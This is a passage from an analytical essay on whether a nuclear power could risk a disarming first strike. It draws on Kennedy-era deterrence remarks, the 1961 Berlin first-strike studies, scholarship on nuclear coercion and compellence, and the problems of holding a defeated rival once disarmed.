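President Kennedy's threshold for being deterred was far lower. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had a much larger nuclear force than the Soviet Union. The Soviets had placed missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy thought there were about two dozen. Preble and Ruiz quote him telling McNamara afterwards that those missiles alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me".

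McNamara and Kennedy had different purposes, which helps explain the difference. McNamara was setting a planning standard for an enemy whose tolerance he did not know, so he had reason to aim high. Kennedy was describing what would have stopped him, so his remark is better evidence of how a president might weigh a first strike. It is also closer to Tom Sauer's view that threatening one major city is enough to deter.

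Winter-Levy described a long-running dispute over how much the number of weapons surviving a first strike matters. Most academic specialists think it hardly matters unless the attacker can be highly confident of destroying them all. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Preble and Ruiz quote, argues that once tens of nuclear weapons have hit major cities, the size of the attack matters little. Standard estimates leave out fire, fallout and the likely collapse of society. His argument is a good reason to doubt that losing 100 cities would be much worse than losing 50, but it is less relevant to a disarming strike, which aims to reduce the number of warheads that arrive in retaliation from hundreds to a handful.

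But damage limitation explains only why a leader would prefer to lose two cities once a nuclear war had become unavoidable, not why a leader would start one. In the worked example, even the attack that met all three conditions let about three warheads through. At a million deaths each, the American Physical Society study's estimate for a large city, the attacker would lose about 3 million people in a war it had chosen to start.

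### Deaths in the target country and the nuclear taboo

The formula leaves out deaths in the rival country, although these have also restrained leaders. A June 1961 Joint Chiefs of Staff report estimated that a full American attack would kill about half the Soviet population, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

That plan included cities. An attack on nuclear forces alone would kill fewer people, but still a great many. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation of an attack on the United States in which the blasts at silos and bomber bases and the fallout from the silos together killed between 6.5 million and about 22 million people.

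Pimpale argues that lower casualties would weaken leaders' restraint. He writes that American leaders in the 1950s recoiled from the expected death toll even though they had nuclear primacy. If accurate weapons with very small warheads cut the toll to tens of thousands, as he infers from Lieber and Press's work, he thinks a disarming strike would fall "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start".

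His estimate assumes the attacker knows where the targets are. A small warhead can destroy a silo if it lands close enough, but it is much less useful against a mobile launcher that could be anywhere in a hundred square kilometres. An attacker unsure where its targets were would have to use larger weapons or more of them, which would kill more civilians. A surprise attack in peacetime would kill the fewest, but that is also when leaders would have the least reason to order one.

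The taboo may also rest on more than the number of deaths. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to disarm or subdue the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. These reasons would still apply to an attack that killed 50,000 people.

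Pimpale is probably right that a lower toll would make a strike easier to consider, especially for a leader who already feared an attack. But a lower toll would not reduce the deaths at home if the strike failed, and the fear of those deaths alone has been enough to deter leaders.

### The American first-strike studies of 1961

The Berlin crisis of 1961 left a rare record of American officials discussing a first strike while their country was far ahead in nuclear weapons. In June, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded a settlement by December that would make West Berlin a neutral city. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles.

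The American armed forces had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive strike since 1957, according to The American Prospect (1994), and senior military and intelligence officials briefed Kennedy on them in July 1961. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected that in late 1963 the United States would have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, thought the existing war plan was far too destructive for the crisis. His memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), noted that planners expected the plan to kill 37% to 54% of the Soviet population, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours. He asked whether the president would really order such an attack if Soviet forces defeated three Western divisions on the way to Berlin. He also considered Soviet retaliation inevitable,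 probably against American and European cities.

Kaysen proposed that the military study a much smaller first strike on Soviet long-range forces. He estimated that the initial attack might kill between 500,000 and 1 million people. The United States would keep much of its force in reserve to discourage the Soviet Union from using its surviving weapons against cities.

He saw a "fair probability" of substantial success but warned of "a wide range of outcomes". If the Soviet Union detected the attack, it might launch most of its force. Some weapons might escape no matter how skilfully the crews carried out their mission. The number of missile sites was also uncertain.

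Kennedy took the idea of a first strike seriously enough to ask the military about it. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) reports that his questions in September covered the feasibility of a limited first strike, the danger of a false alarm, and whether an attack could spare cities and China. At a meeting on 20 September, General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and land-based missiles, advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy did not comment on this advice. Power also doubted the estimate of 20 Soviet launch pads, but the other two senior generals in the room disagreed with him.

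General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan in October. He did not object to striking first, which was already an option in American planning, but Burr describes his reply as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's limited version. This rejection left Kennedy with only the massive attack. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*, as described by Digital Commonwealth, Kaysen said that he and his colleagues had never encouraged anyone to put their plan in place.

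Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October, so Kennedy never had to choose between a first strike and defeat in Berlin, and we cannot conclude that he would always have refused to strike. But the episode supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani on the importance of trust. The generals could not agree on a count of about 20 launch pads, and a modern attacker would have to be confident about hundreds of targets, many of them mobile. The episode also counts somewhat against Pimpale's argument about casualties, because a plan that might have killed less than a hundredth as many people as the existing one still did not win approval.

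### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

A state might benefit from nuclear superiority without ever launching an attack. In his 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent is more likely to back down. On this view, even an advantage well short of a disarming capability is valuable.

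Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find much less evidence of such leverage. They studied compellence, the use of threats to make another state do something. Preble and Ruiz cite Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 finding that states with a nuclear monopoly succeeded in 16% of their attempts at compellence, compared with 33% for states without nuclear weapons.

A state with a nuclear monopoly faces an opponent that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is the position a disarming capability is meant to create. If threats from that position still fail five times out of six, removing the danger of retaliation is probably not enough to make rivals obey. This failure rate does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear-armed states may demand more, and the figures would not include a weaker state that gave way before anyone threatened it.

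Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, and also when carrying them out would have serious political, economic and social consequences. A disarming capability would remove only the risk of retaliation.

Kroenig's supporters often cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in the face of American superiority. Preble and Ruiz reply that Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in return. He kept the deal secret, even from his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, which helped create the belief that firmness alone had worked. Their evidence rules out a simple American victory, but superiority could still have helped Kennedy get better terms, since the missiles in Turkey were already obsolete and the Soviet concession was public.

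Preble and Ruiz also draw on a logical objection from Sechser. If the nuclear balance decided who would back down, and both sides knew the balance, the weaker side would give way at once and there would be no crisis. This is a good argument against treating the balance as decisive, but the balance could still make the weaker side more likely to back down. A large imbalance might also have the opposite effect. Preble and Ruiz cite research on very unequal nuclear crises in which the weaker side showed more resolve because its survival was at stake.

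None of these cases involved a state that both sides believed could disarm its rival. Kroenig's theory predicts very strong leverage in such a case, because the leading state would expect to suffer almost nothing. The historical evidence gives reasons to doubt the theory but cannot test this most extreme case.

### Coercion without a strike

Pimpale thinks a known disarming capability would give its owner enormous bargaining power even if the owner never fired a weapon. But a rival would give way without a fight only if it believed both that the strike would work and that the leader would order it.

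A leader who does not trust the capability cannot easily use it as a threat. In the table above, the leader who feels safe needs a 99.5% chance of success. If the real chance is 95%, threatening to strike would be a bluff, and a rival that understood this could refuse the leader's demands. Refusing would still be risky, because the rival might have misjudged the leader or the technology. It might give way on a minor dispute but not on its independence or its government's survival.

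The leading state could therefore make a series of small demands, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* discusses this approach, known as salami-slicing. The concessions could add up to something close to control. But leaders' reactions depend on domestic politics and even personal honour, so the leading state could not know which demand would provoke a war.

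Making a threat more automatic might make it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this by surveying more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. They described an imagined crisis in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, while others read that humans would control it.

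Automation made the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable. These effects are modest for such a drastic step, and Britain has nuclear weapons. A state facing a disarming strike could also automate its retaliation, which would make the attacker more cautious but expose the world to a computer error.

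Open superiority could also provoke an attack. Defense Priorities cites an argument that in a crisis, small nuclear powers have reason to use their weapons early and on a large scale, before an enemy can destroy them.

### Other nuclear states and the aftermath

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and disarming one of them would leave eight, including the attacker. If the United States had a 95% chance of disarming Russia and an independent 95% chance of disarming China, it would have about a 90% chance of disarming both. If China had to disarm the United States, Russia, Britain and France, with the same independent chance against each, it would have about an 81% chance of disarming all four. The attacks would have to be nearly simultaneous, because every other government would go on alert once it learned of the first one.

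Alliances make it harder for China than for the United States to rely on a disarming first strike. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Pimpale thinks it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would use nuclear weapons to avenge the United States, since China could destroy them in return. But a Chinese leader who counted on their restraint would risk losing several cities.

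The wider effects of a strike might also harm the attacker. Smoke from burning cities could rise high enough to block sunlight and damage harvests worldwide, though scientists disagree about how severe this would be. Small explosions at remote silos would probably produce much less smoke than attacks near cities, but a failed strike could lead to large-scale retaliation against cities.

Even a completely successful strike would not give the attacker control of the defeated country. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Winter-Levy also noted that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but little ability to make it do what they want.

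North Korea is weak evidence on this point, because it has nuclear weapons and a disarmed state would not. Vietnam and Afghanistan are closer comparisons, but the United States was trying to keep friendly governments in power there. A state that only wanted to stop a rival from interfering with its plans would have an easier task and might not need to occupy any territory.

After a successful strike, the attacker would still have to keep the rival disarmed. Russia and China both know how to build nuclear weapons, and an attack would give their people strong reasons to want them again. To prevent rearmament, the attacker would need inspectors with access to the whole country, or would have to keep bombing anything that looked like a weapons programme for as long as it wanted to preserve its advantage.
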